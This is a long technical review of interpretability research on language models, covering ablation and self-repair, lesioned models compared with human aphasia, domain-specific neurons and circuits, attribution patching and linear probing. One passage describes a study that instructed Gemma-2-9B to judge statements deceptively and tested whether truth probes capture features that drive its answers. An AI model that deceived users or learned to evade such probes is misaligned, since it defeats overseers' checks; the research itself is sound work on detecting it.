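Researchers disagree about whether the backups take over. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the backups are counterweights, which oppose the main signal even in the intact model. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the margin for the correct answer, and a later neuron subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds. The intact model's margin is 3. Removing the first neuron lowers the margin to 0, a loss of 3 instead of 5, even though no other neuron has replaced its contribution.

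They tested this idea on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge factual statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the margin between the two verdicts. The researchers varied the signal in those neurons in steps and measured how 81 later parts responded. The contributions of 68 parts changed roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a dormant backup would do nothing until the signal was weak enough and then switch on. Of those 68 parts, 52 opposed the main neurons. The researchers had chosen the 81 parts because they affected the scores of words such as "true" and "false", so other parts may behave differently. On the "Mary and John" task, seven of the ten heads they could test also behaved as counterweights, though Gong and colleagues describe the backups in that circuit as dormant.

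The amount of compensation also varies with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of name task to six Pythia models and removed enough heads from each to directly reduce the margin by 0.5. The other parts compensated for the whole loss in the model with 410 million parameters, but in the model with 12 billion, the margin still fell by about 0.38.

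Much of the difference came from heads that lower the score of a name the model already favours. Once the name's score drops, these heads subtract less, which offsets part of the loss. They normally subtracted about 1.1 from the margin in the smaller model and only 0.2 in the larger one, so the larger model had less to regain. The larger model still had working backups. In a second test with a somewhat larger lesion, preventing selected heads from responding raised the harm by about 0.30. If other capabilities follow the same pattern, ablation underestimates the importance of parts more in small models than in large ones. Gupta and colleagues studied only this task, with sentences built from templates.

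### Crossed deficits without separate modules

Self-repair hides dependence, but ablation can also suggest a separation that isn't there. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, modelled a reading disorder in which a person with brain damage may read "river" as "ocean". Their networks worked out a word's meaning from its spelling and then pronounced it. *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* gave abstract words fewer features of meaning than concrete words. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning impaired the reading of abstract words more. Severe damage to the units that complete a partly formed meaning impaired the reading of concrete words more, because concrete words have more features and so rely more on that completion. The result was a double dissociation, even though neither part of the network was used for only one kind of word.

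A hypothetical example shows why partial damage can do this. Suppose two tasks both use pathways P and Q. The first task needs at least 60% of P and 30% of Q, and the second needs at least 30% of P and 60% of Q. Destroying half of P stops the first task but not the second, and destroying half of Q does the reverse. Destroying all of either pathway stops both tasks.

Removing the whole pathway would reveal the shared dependence, but only if the experimenter knows how far the pathway extends. Armstrong and colleagues masked the 2% of neurons most selective for each kind of text. Those neurons might be a whole pathway or part of a larger one that several kinds of text share.

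Some critics reply that a network whose parts are all alike doesn't produce genuine double dissociations, and that Plaut and Shallice's network had parts with different roles. That is true, but those parts handled different stages of reading, not different kinds of word. Davies concludes in *Double Dissociation* that a double dissociation supports separate modules as the best explanation, though not the only possible one. Testing several degrees of damage helps decide between the explanations, because a deficit that appears only when damage is partial suggests that two abilities rely on a shared part to different degrees.

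### Artificial aphasia

Several groups have compared damaged language models with people who have aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) studied five models of about a billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. They damaged one weight matrix in one layer at a time by setting a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its weights to zero. Four of the seven matrices in a layer belong to the attention block, where the query and key matrices determine which tokens a head draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. The other three form the feed-forward block.

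The damaged models answered 20 prompts, such as a request to describe a happy childhood memory or to repeat the word "catastrophe". Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms, including invented words, missing function words and drifting off topic.

Attention and feed-forward damage produced at least one symptom about equally often, in 56.8% and 59.4% of outputs, but in different mixtures. Feed-forward damage led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention damage disproportionately affected fluency and the forms of words. To summarize the difference, the researchers compared lesions of the same layer and severity in the same model, took the difference in the rate of each symptom, and computed

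distance = √(sum of the 21 squared differences)

The result was 3.73 percentage points overall, and zeroing the whole matrix gave 8.05. The effects also depended on which layers were damaged. Many problems with meaning and grammar came mainly from damage to early layers, while problems with fluency and word forms peaked when the damage was about 60% of the way through the model. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect.

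The difference between attention and feed-forward damage is reliable but small. A one-level change in severity typically shifted the mixture of symptoms by about as much, 3.68 points. Given the symptoms of a single lesion in a model it had not seen before, a classifier correctly identified the kind of block damaged about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The blocks are therefore only weakly selective for these symptoms. Smaller groups of neurons could still be much more selective, since a capability need not fill a whole matrix or stay within one layer.

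Their controls leave some doubt about how many of the symptoms the lesions caused. On prompts that asked for connected text, the average rate of repetition, stock phrases and off-topic remarks was 32.3% in the intact models and 33.4% in the damaged ones. In one Gemma model, zeroing the key matrices in 13 layers cut answers to about a tenth of their normal length, while zeroing as many weights at random barely changed their length. Yet symptoms appeared in 83% of answers after the random damage and 80% after the damage to the key matrices. The researchers also tried replacing weights with the average weight of their matrix instead of zero and got similar results, but the averages were so close to zero that this hardly changed the lesion.

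In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. When the researchers zeroed 25% of the weights in one type of feed-forward matrix across several layers, 41% of answers got stuck in repetition, compared with 2% for the same damage to key matrices. Other layers may have compensated for the single damaged layer, or the test may have been too coarse to detect the effect, so the result doesn't show that the layer was unused. The result is also consistent with Gupta and colleagues' finding that larger models compensate less, because they compared models after equal direct losses, and damaging one layer may cause a smaller direct loss in a larger model.

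Damaged models did not closely resemble people with aphasia. Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 samples of human speech, most of them from people with aphasia, for the same symptoms. Grammatical symptoms averaged 18.5% in the human samples and 1.1% in the models, while repetition, stock phrases and off-topic remarks were about twice as common in the models. Clinicians rated a smaller set, in which 50 of 306 human texts and none of the 255 model texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome.

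Two other studies from 2026 report closer matches, but they chose and scored their lesions differently. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which it is fluent but makes little sense. They fine-tuned a standard model, OLMo, and its mixture-of-experts relative, OLMoE, on transcripts from each group of patients. They then damaged up to 2% of the units in the original models, choosing those that had contributed most to this training. In the main test they gave these units random new weights instead of zeroing them, since damaged brain tissue often stays active, as Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Bridging Brains and Models*. That earlier study also restored some language ability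 by retraining the undamaged experts, so an immediate loss need not be permanent.

The 2026 study scored the models on a text version of a clinical test, which combines four abilities into one number from 0 to 100. Scores fell as the damage increased, and fell further than after random damage of the same size. But a single measure of severity can't distinguish Broca's aphasia from Wernicke's, and in OLMo the final scores were similar for the two kinds of lesion. The evidence that the damage produced two distinct disorders consists mainly of sample answers to the question "How are you today?". A classifier did distinguish the two disorders, but in the output of the fine-tuned models, not the damaged ones. The intact models scored 94 to 95, just above the clinical cut-off of 93.8, so even slight damage could count as aphasia.

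In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), Yang, Guan and colleagues had LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, name pictures from a clinical test. They multiplied some of the weights in one layer by random factors, trying 4,000 combinations of layer, share of weights changed and amount of noise, each with 50 random seeds. For each of 278 people with aphasia, they looked for the run with the closest counts of correct answers and six kinds of error. The closest run matched at least six of the seven counts for 97.8% of the people, and all seven for 79.5%.

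Close matches are less surprising than they sound, because there were 200,000 runs to choose from. When the researchers drew only five combinations at random, at least one matched six or more counts for 34.9% of the people. The figure was 25.8% for artificial results that kept the spread of each count but broke the links between counts. The rate for real results was therefore 1.35 times as high, though some of the difference may arise because real counts have to add up to the number of pictures.

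Their search shows that some lesion can usually imitate a given patient's errors, whereas Roll and colleagues asked whether lesions in general produce human patterns of error. The findings are compatible, and neither requires a separate part for each disorder. As Yang and colleagues added more noise to LLaVA's late layers, the model replaced correct names first with words related in meaning and then with invented words. The kind of error therefore depended on how severely the same layers were damaged.

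## Neurons behind language and different kinds of reasoning

People with aphasia can lose much of their language and still reason well. *Separating logic and language* (Michalowski, 2026) describes research by Evelina Fedorenko and Hope Kean at MIT in which people with severely impaired language did well on logical reasoning tasks. Brain imaging also suggests that language and reasoning use different brain regions. The language network is far more active when people read sentences than when they read lists of made-up words, and it shows little activity during arithmetic. Hard problems of many kinds, including mathematics and computer code, engage a different set of regions, the multiple demand network. Thinking about what other people believe engages the theory of mind network, and judging how objects will fall or collide engages a network for intuitive physics. Three groups of researchers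 have looked for similar divisions inside language models.

### A brain-imaging test applied to models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, tested language models with the method used to locate the language network in a person's brain. Each of 18 models read 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words. The researchers measured the activity of each model's units, which are the individual numbers in the residual stream after each layer, not feed-forward neurons. They ranked the units by how reliably each was more active for the sentences, using a t-value (the difference between the two average activations divided by the uncertainty in that difference), and called the top 1% language units. A model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide has 131,072 units, so about 1,311 are language units.

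Every model has a top 1% of units, so the ranking alone can't show that a model has specialized parts. The researchers tested the units on new material and found they were more active for sentences than for equations or C++ code. They also ablated the units in ten models. With its language units ablated, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool", but with as many random units ablated, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Ablating even the top 0.125% of units lowered scores on three sets of language tests by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

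Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, doubt that these units form a language network. A few units in a layer can have values up to 20 times as large as the rest, and even rounding those values off can ruin a model. If the language units include some of these outliers, setting the language units to zero would wreck the model whatever they contribute to language, and a random sample of units would probably miss most of the outliers. Large values alone don't raise a unit's t-value, which weakens the objection, but outliers could still consistently respond more strongly to sentences.

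Even if the units do serve language, ablating them doesn't show whether language is separate from thought in the model. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units can't understand the question, so it fails any task posed in words. An examiner can give a person with aphasia a puzzle in pictures, but a text-only model can only receive the puzzle as text.

The same method gave mixed results for reasoning. To find counterparts of the multiple demand network, the researchers compared activity on hard and easy arithmetic problems, then removed the top 1% of units and gave the models 4,914 multiple-choice mathematics questions. In three of ten models, this hurt performance on difficult questions more than removing random units did. For theory of mind, they compared stories about a person with a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map, and found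 specialized units in four of ten models. With only ten stories of each kind, chance alone would give about 1% of units a t-value above 2.6, so many of the selected units may have no consistent preference for either kind of story. All the models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones might be more specialized.

### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues looked for parts of a model that are enough to perform a task, not just parts whose loss harms it. They tested five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on five formal and five functional tasks. The formal tasks concern the form of language: matching a verb to its subject, choosing "he" or "she", using "ever" only where the sentence allows it, completing "Roses are a type of", and forming the plural of a made-up word. The functional tasks use language to reason or recall: the "Mary and John" task, tracking which box holds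 an object, remembering an object's colour, naming a country's capital, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year.

They treated each model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and an edge is the direct contribution of one node to the input of a later one. For each task they estimated the importance of every edge, then took the most important ones until the resulting circuit was at least 85% faithful. Faithfulness is

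*F* = (*m*_C − *m*_∅) / (*m* − *m*_∅)

where *m* is the full model's score on the original text and *m*_∅ is its score on a corrupted version that calls for a different answer. To get *m*_C, they ran the model on the original text but gave every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted version. In their illustration, the text is "First, there was one trult. Now, there are two", and the score is the model's preference for "trults" over "trult". The full model scores 3.51, the corrupted run −2.41 and the circuit 3.29, so *F* = 5.70 / 5.92, or 0.96.

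While the circuit is being tested, the rest of the model still processes the corrupted text and supplies everything the two versions have in common, such as the fact that the sentence counts trults. A faithful circuit therefore needs to contain only what distinguishes the two answers, whereas a detachable module would need more.

They compared circuits by overlap and by cross-task faithfulness. Overlap, or intersection over union, is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. Cross-task faithfulness is the value of *F* when a circuit found for one task performs another.

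The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. These figures are well above chance, since simulated random circuits mostly overlapped with the real ones by less than 0.02. But the formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with one another than with the functional tasks. When the researchers grouped tasks by their patterns of overlap, the task of choosing a later year clustered with three grammar tasks, and the "Roses are a type of" task clustered with the tasks about people and objects.

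An overlap of 0.15 is more substantial than it looks, because even nearly identical tasks overlap by well under 1. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country overlapped by only 0.43. In Llama-3, the circuits for three versions of the later-year task, about years, prices and rising sequences, overlapped by 0.25 to 0.31. Differences in circuit size also limit how high the overlap can be. The pronoun circuit contained 0.40% of a model's edges on average and the "Roses" circuit 4.75%, so even if the first lay entirely inside the second, their overlap would be only about 0.08.

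Every circuit included every feed-forward block. Of the edges common to all tasks, 69% connected one feed-forward block to another, and they ran through the whole depth of the model. Leaving out the common edges shrank the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. When the researchers rewrote the functional tasks in forms such as "1842 < 18", their overlap with the formal tasks in Llama-3 remained low but above zero, so the overlap did not arise because the functional tasks were written in sentences.

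Cross-task faithfulness separated the groups better. The median score was 0.11 when a circuit for one formal task performed another, 0.14 between functional tasks, and 0.01 or 0.05 across the groups, depending on the direction. Grouping the tasks by these scores put all five formal tasks together, apart from the functional ones. The division was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole nodes, or from individual numbers in the nodes' outputs, instead of edges. But the absolute scores in the main test were low, with a typical formal circuit recovering only about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task.

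Circuits that share few edges can still perform similar functions if the shared edges are the important ones, because overlap counts every edge equally. They can also do so if the model has several routes to the same answer. Hanna and colleagues favour the view that models have a loose collection of grammatical mechanisms, and that different combinations of them can solve the same task. They count this as evidence against strict modules, because a module should be both necessary and sufficient for its task, and no single route is necessary when another can produce the same answer.

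### How attribution patching finds important neurons

Han and colleagues studied individual feed-forward neurons in much larger models, which have between 1.3 and 2.5 million such neurons each. Replacing each neuron's activation separately would require one run of the model for every neuron on every problem. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these replacements at once from two ordinary runs and one backward calculation.

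Take the prompt "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and the alternative "The key on the table", which calls for "is". The model processes both, and the researchers record each neuron's activation *z* at the last token before the answer. They then compute *L*, the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". The backward calculation gives the gradient, which is how steeply *L* would change if a neuron's activation changed slightly. A neuron's attribution is the product of the two quantities:

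attribution = (*z*_original − *z*_alternative) × ∂*L*/∂*z*

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2. Its attribution is (3.0 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.5, so replacing its "keys" activation with its "key" activation should lower the preference for "are" by about 0.5. A neuron whose activation changes by 4 but whose gradient is 0.01 has an attribution of only 0.04, because later layers make little use of the change. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts has an attribution of zero, even if the model can't process the sentence correctly without it. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's attributions over all the problems in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which is 1,311 in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

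The formula assumes that *L* changes linearly with a neuron's activation, and it can miss neurons when that is false. If *L* rises by 1 for each unit of activation up to 2 and then levels off, lowering the activation from 3 to 0 reduces *L* by 2, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the attribution is zero too. Hanna and colleagues used a variant that averages the gradient over several points between the two versions, which would catch this neuron. Han and colleagues used the simpler formula but then replaced the activations of the chosen neurons and measured the effect, which reveals neurons that were wrongly included but not those that were missed.

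### Four domains in larger models

Their 46 tasks cover language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. A physical task might be to judge whether a rubber duck floats or sinks, and a social task to judge how Ali feels after winning a competition. The top neurons for two tasks overlapped by an average of 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains, on the same measure Hanna and colleagues used. Ablating these neurons, as in the test described earlier, did about ten times as much harm within a domain as outside it. Both differences held in all six models.

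The averages for the six models differ a good deal between domains. The last two columns give the percentage points of accuracy lost after ablating the neurons for one task in the domain.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on same domain | Loss on other domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
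| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The case for a social module is weak. Ablating neurons from the other three domains lowered performance on the social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half as much as ablating neurons for other social tasks did, and neither comparison for this domain was statistically significant. Formal reasoning dominates the overall average because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs in which one task's neurons are ablated and another task is tested. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average loss within domains from 25.9 points to 19.1.

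Many of those 20 tasks are very similar. Eight of them cover every combination of addition or multiplication (with their inverses), two or three numbers, and digits or words. We would expect "149 + 577 + 205 =" and "132 − 129 =" to share neurons. Han and colleagues do report that less similar tasks in the domain, such as mathematics and computer code, share substantially more neurons than tasks from different domains, but the 32-point loss still partly reflects how similar the arithmetic tasks are.

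Even two tasks in the same domain typically share less than a quarter of their top neurons. For two sets of 1,311 neurons, an overlap of 12.9% means about 300 in common, or 23% of each set, and 3.0% means about 76. Random sets would typically have one or two in common, so the sharing is well above chance, and it is greater within domains than across them. If each domain has a module, the tasks in that domain use rather different parts of it.

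The size of the losses depends on the kind of ablation. Han and colleagues' patching pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer. When they used mean ablation instead in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss on formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the loss on physical reasoning fell from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses in other domains also fell, to 0.6 points, so the neurons still looked selective. But removing the neurons' information did much less harm than falsifying it, perhaps because other neurons carried the same information.

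Removing language neurons had almost no effect on reasoning in this study, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues' models could do nothing without their language units. "Language" means something different in each study. Han and colleagues used minimal pairs such as "this hat" and "these hats", which pick out neurons that handle a point of grammar, and a model can lose those and still understand a question. In one demonstration, they asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from a fresh one. Without its language neurons, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. Without its physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with nonsense, which picks out units involved in anything that makes text meaningful, including what a model needs to understand a problem at all.

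### Wording, answers and a model that can't reason

Tasks in the same domain tend to use the same words, so they could share neurons without sharing any reasoning. Han and colleagues checked for this in two ways.

They first ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They scored a pair of problems as correct only if the model got both versions right, so guessing would give 25%. GPT-2 scored 77% on the language tasks but 3% on formal, 5% on physical and 9% on social reasoning. It fell below chance on reasoning because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions. Its within-domain overlap was 2.67 times its cross-domain overlap, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models, and without the language tasks the ratio dropped to 1.57. GPT-2 was given the same prompts as the large models, so the wording alone doesn't produce the full pattern in every model.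 However, the large models have about 200 to 1,000 times as many weights, so GPT-2 would differ from them in many ways even if it could reason. Attribution patching can also find little when a model responds the same way to both versions of a problem.

As a second check, the researchers grouped the 46 tasks by the similarity of their prompts and measured how well the groups matched the four domains, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. Among the text measures, sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of whole sentences, scored 0.39, averaged word vectors 0.36, shared vocabulary 0.12, and Qwen's own token embeddings 0.04. In a regression, being in the same domain still predicted greater neuron overlap after adjusting for each text measure. The coefficient for sharing a domain was between 0.38 and 0.47 after adjusting for any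 of the other three measures, but only 0.14 after adjusting for sentence embeddings. Similarity of meaning therefore seems to explain much of the domain effect, but not all of it.

These measures describe the prompts but not the answers. All the arithmetic tasks and many of the code tasks end in a number. Because the researchers measured attributions at the last token before the answer, neurons that help choose which digit to write would count as important for all of these tasks. Tasks that require the same reasoning but different kinds of answer would test this possibility.

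### Why the two circuit studies disagree

Hanna and colleagues found no distinct grammar network when they measured overlap, while Han and colleagues found four distinct domains. Similar tasks overlapped by about the same amount in both studies, 0.15 between formal tasks in the first and 12.9% within domains in the second. The results differ for dissimilar tasks, which overlapped by 0.11 in the first study and 3.0% in the second.

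Much of this difference probably comes from how many parts each study counted. When Han and colleagues selected more neurons for each task, the contrast between domains shrank. The overlaps below are averages over six models. The losses are for Qwen2.5-32B, in percentage points.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
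| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

When 5% of neurons are selected, overlap within domains is only 1.4 times overlap across them, the same ratio as between Hanna and colleagues' 0.15 and 0.11. Larger sets overlap more by chance, as Han and colleagues note, but two random sets of 5% would overlap by only about 2.6%, far less than 10.2%. The neurons that matter most to a task tend to be specific to its domain, and those that matter somewhat less serve several domains. Hanna and colleagues had to include the less important parts because they required a circuit to reproduce 85% of the model's performance. Han and colleagues required only that changing the selected neurons harm performance, and a few neurons can meet that requirement without being nearly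 enough to perform the task.

The measured overlap between circuits also depends on which parts of the model are compared. Hanna and colleagues treat a feed-forward block, which contains tens of thousands of neurons, as a single node in their graph. If grammar uses some neurons in a block and arithmetic uses others, both circuits contain the block and may contain the same edges, but an analysis by neuron would show no overlap. Even their finest analysis used the numbers in a block's output, to which all its neurons contribute, rather than the neurons themselves.

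The two studies also used different tasks. Hanna and colleagues' functional group combines world knowledge, arithmetic comparison and keeping track of a situation, and Han and colleagues wouldn't expect those to share neurons either. The studies conflict more directly on grammar, where Han and colleagues found overlaps of 9.9% within the domain and 1.0% outside it. Six of their eight language tasks come from one collection of minimal pairs, and three of those six test whether words like "this" or "these" agree with a noun. Hanna and colleagues chose five tasks that were more varied. Their models were also smaller and hadn't been trained to follow instructions, though they expect such training would make little difference.

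In both studies, testing what the parts do separated the groups more sharply than counting shared parts. In Han and colleagues' study, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain effects was about 4 for overlap and 10 for ablation. In the other study, the formal tasks formed their own group only when measured by cross-task faithfulness.

The last row of the table matters most for someone who wants to remove an ability. Changing 0.05% of Qwen's neurons lowered accuracy by only 15 points in the target domain and by about 8% as much in other domains. Changing 5% lowered it by 43 points in the target domain and by 39% as much in the others. Some of the extra harm may be general disruption, since 5% of this model is about 88,000 neurons. Either way, a lesion large enough to remove most of the ability is less selective than a small one.

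### How far the resemblance to the brain goes

Han and colleagues conclude that the models have a modular architecture that mirrors the human brain. The models' neurons do group by domain more than wording alone would predict, but the comparison with the brain is indirect. The researchers recorded no brain activity, and they acknowledge that many of their tasks "have not been directly tested against neural responses". They assigned some tasks to a domain based on a general description of what a brain network does. They also fixed the number of groups at four before grouping tasks by neuron overlap, so the result shows that four groups fit fairly well, but not that four is the right number.

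The layout also differs. The brain's networks occupy particular regions, whereas in the models the important neurons for all four domains are mixed together in the same middle and late layers. Only the language neurons also appear in substantial numbers in the early layers. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* reports that models lack the highly localized specialization of some biological systems, and that their clusters of skills partly resemble the distributed organization of bird and small-mammal brains.

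The boundaries of language in the human brain are also unsettled. *The brain's language network is more extensive than previously thought* (Trafton, 2026) reports that MIT researchers used scans of more than 700 people to identify 17 regions outside the classic language areas that also take part in understanding language. Hanna and colleagues note that some neuroscientists reject a sharp division between the form of language and its use, and that others dispute where word meaning ends and world knowledge begins. Their "Roses are a type of" task falls on the border between word meaning and world knowledge. Working out what a speaker implies is another borderline case, because it engages some of the brain regions that support theory of mind. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) tests whether language models use separate or shared mechanisms for these two abilities and reports evidence that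 the two are integrated.

*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) compares models and brains more directly, by measuring how well models specialized for particular kinds of thinking predict activity in the matching brain systems. It reports that specialization improves these predictions, which is evidence that the categories are meaningful in both brains and models. But researchers specialized these models on purpose, so the result can't show that a general model's physics neurons correspond to the brain's network for physics.

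Active neurons use energy in the brain, which might favour using a separate few for each task, but nothing in a language model's training penalizes active neurons. Han and colleagues argue that if both systems are modular anyway, modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, perhaps because it keeps computations from interfering with one another. But the two systems did not develop independently, which weakens the argument. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people tend to write about sums, feelings and falling objects in different places and different words. A model could pick up the boundaries between these domains from its training text, and a system that learned from something else might divide its work differently.

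## What probes and activity patterns show about subjects and languages

Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. In many other studies, researchers instead record a model's activations while it processes different kinds of text, then look for patterns that correlate with a subject or a language. This method takes less compute and doesn't require matched pairs of problems. However, researchers need an intervention such as ablation to show whether the model uses a pattern.

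### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, researchers run the model on texts whose labels they know and save the activations at one layer. Barez and colleagues write the linear probe as

*ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns, and *g* turns the resulting score into a predicted label. Suppose the labels are biology and history, *h* contains only the numbers 2 and 1, the probe's weights for them are 1.5 and −0.5, and *b* is −1. The score is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 1.5. If *g* is the usual function 1/(1 + *e*^−score), the probe gives biology a probability of 82%.

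A probe with thousands of weights can memorize its examples, so researchers test it on new ones. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained probes on 80% of its examples to predict whether a step in a mathematics solution added, subtracted or multiplied, then tested them on the other 20%. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews two further checks. One compares the result with that of a probe trained on random features, which can themselves contain a good deal of information. The other is a control task that trains a probe on arbitrary labels, which it can learn only by memorizing. A probe that does almost as well on the control task as on the real one may have learned the answers itself instead of reading them from the model. Linear probes are less prone to this than more complex ones.

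A probe can be accurate even if no neuron is specialized. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, and each one's activation averages a tenth of a standard deviation higher for biology than for history and varies independently of the others. A probe that used one neuron would be right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The sum of all the activations would differ between the two subjects by 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4 standard deviations, so a probe that used the sum would be right 99.9% of the time.

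### Information the model doesn't use

A model can also carry information it doesn't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes controlled tests in which probes accurately read a property that the model's task did not require. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes testing whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how much the model's performance changes.

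In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to judge factual statements deceptively and split its activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Of the 100 features that best matched the probe's weights, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's choice between "true" and "false". Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%. On statements not used to rank the features, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. The features that ranked highly only for the probe had some effect on the answers, but the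 probe's weights were a poor guide to which features affected them most.

Activations can also influence a model's answer when probes read that answer from them poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this for the activations at object positions in the middle layers of a vision model that counts objects. In the final layers, probes read the count well from the same positions, but those activations no longer influence the answer. A failed linear probe also doesn't prove that information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes nonlinear probes that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than linear ones.

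### Four subjects and four kinds of text

Armstrong and colleagues compared probing with ablation in the same three models. Besides English, Spanish, Chinese and code, they studied four academic subjects: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They recorded activity on the questions without the answer options, because in a pilot that included the options, the activations clustered by the letter the model was about to choose instead of by the content of the question.

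A linear probe identified the subject with more than 85% accuracy, which is well above chance but perhaps less impressive than it sounds. Elementary science supplied over 40% of the question pool, and all of its questions came from two collections that the other subjects didn't use, so the probe may have relied partly on differences in style.

To find neurons that favoured one subject or kind of text, the researchers calculated each neuron's share of activity:

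share of neuron *n* for domain *d* = *M*(*d*, *n*) / [sum of *M*(*d*′, *n*) over all domains *d*′]

*M*(*d*, *n*) is the average absolute value of the neuron's activation on text from domain *d*. The researchers also add a tiny constant to the denominator. If a neuron's averages for the four domains are 6, 2, 1 and 1, its share for the first is 6/10, or 60%. A neuron with no preference has a share of 25% for each domain. To meet their 60% threshold, a neuron must be at least 4.5 times as active for one domain as for the average of the other three.

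They then masked the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each domain. They excluded the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall from every mask, because removing those harms performance in every domain. The ranges below cover the three models, after subtracting the harm from random masks.

| Measure | Subjects | Languages and code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons with a share above 60% | 0 of 939,008 | 0.65% to 1.14% |
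| On-target harm, net of random | 0.121 to 0.181 in accuracy | 1.82 to 3.37 nats |
| Off-target harm, net of random | 0.031 to 0.076 in accuracy | −0.060 to 0.006 nats |

An increase in loss of 1.82 nats means that the probability the model gave to the correct token fell about sixfold on average, and an increase of 3.37 nats means it fell about 29-fold. The largest effect was in Mistral-7B, where masking the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats and the loss on English by 0.013. Just 2,293 neurons, or 0.5% of the model's neurons, accounted for 6.09 of those 8.58 nats.

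The selective neurons were scattered among the others. In all of the models, every block of 128 consecutive neurons contained at least one. English and code neurons were spread evenly across the layers, while Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers. This late position suggests that many of the Spanish and Chinese neurons help choose words in those languages, and may contribute less to understanding them.

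Armstrong and colleagues conclude that selective groups form "where and only where training data was modular at the token level". Chinese text and code use largely different tokens, so training on each should mostly change different weights. Questions about cells and questions about equations use much the same English, so training on them should change many of the same weights.

### How far the results support that conclusion

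The contrast between subjects and languages is large, but part of it may come from the measurements. Two languages differ in almost every token, whereas a biology question shares most of its words with a physics question. Averaging over all tokens can hide a neuron that responds to the few words that differ. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.5 on ordinary words and 5 on biological terms, which make up one token in 20 of the biology questions. Its average is 0.725 for biology and 0.5 for each of the other subjects, so its share for biology is only 33%, even though it is ten times as active on biological terms as on ordinary words. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on gradients or relevance might find neurons that theirs missed.

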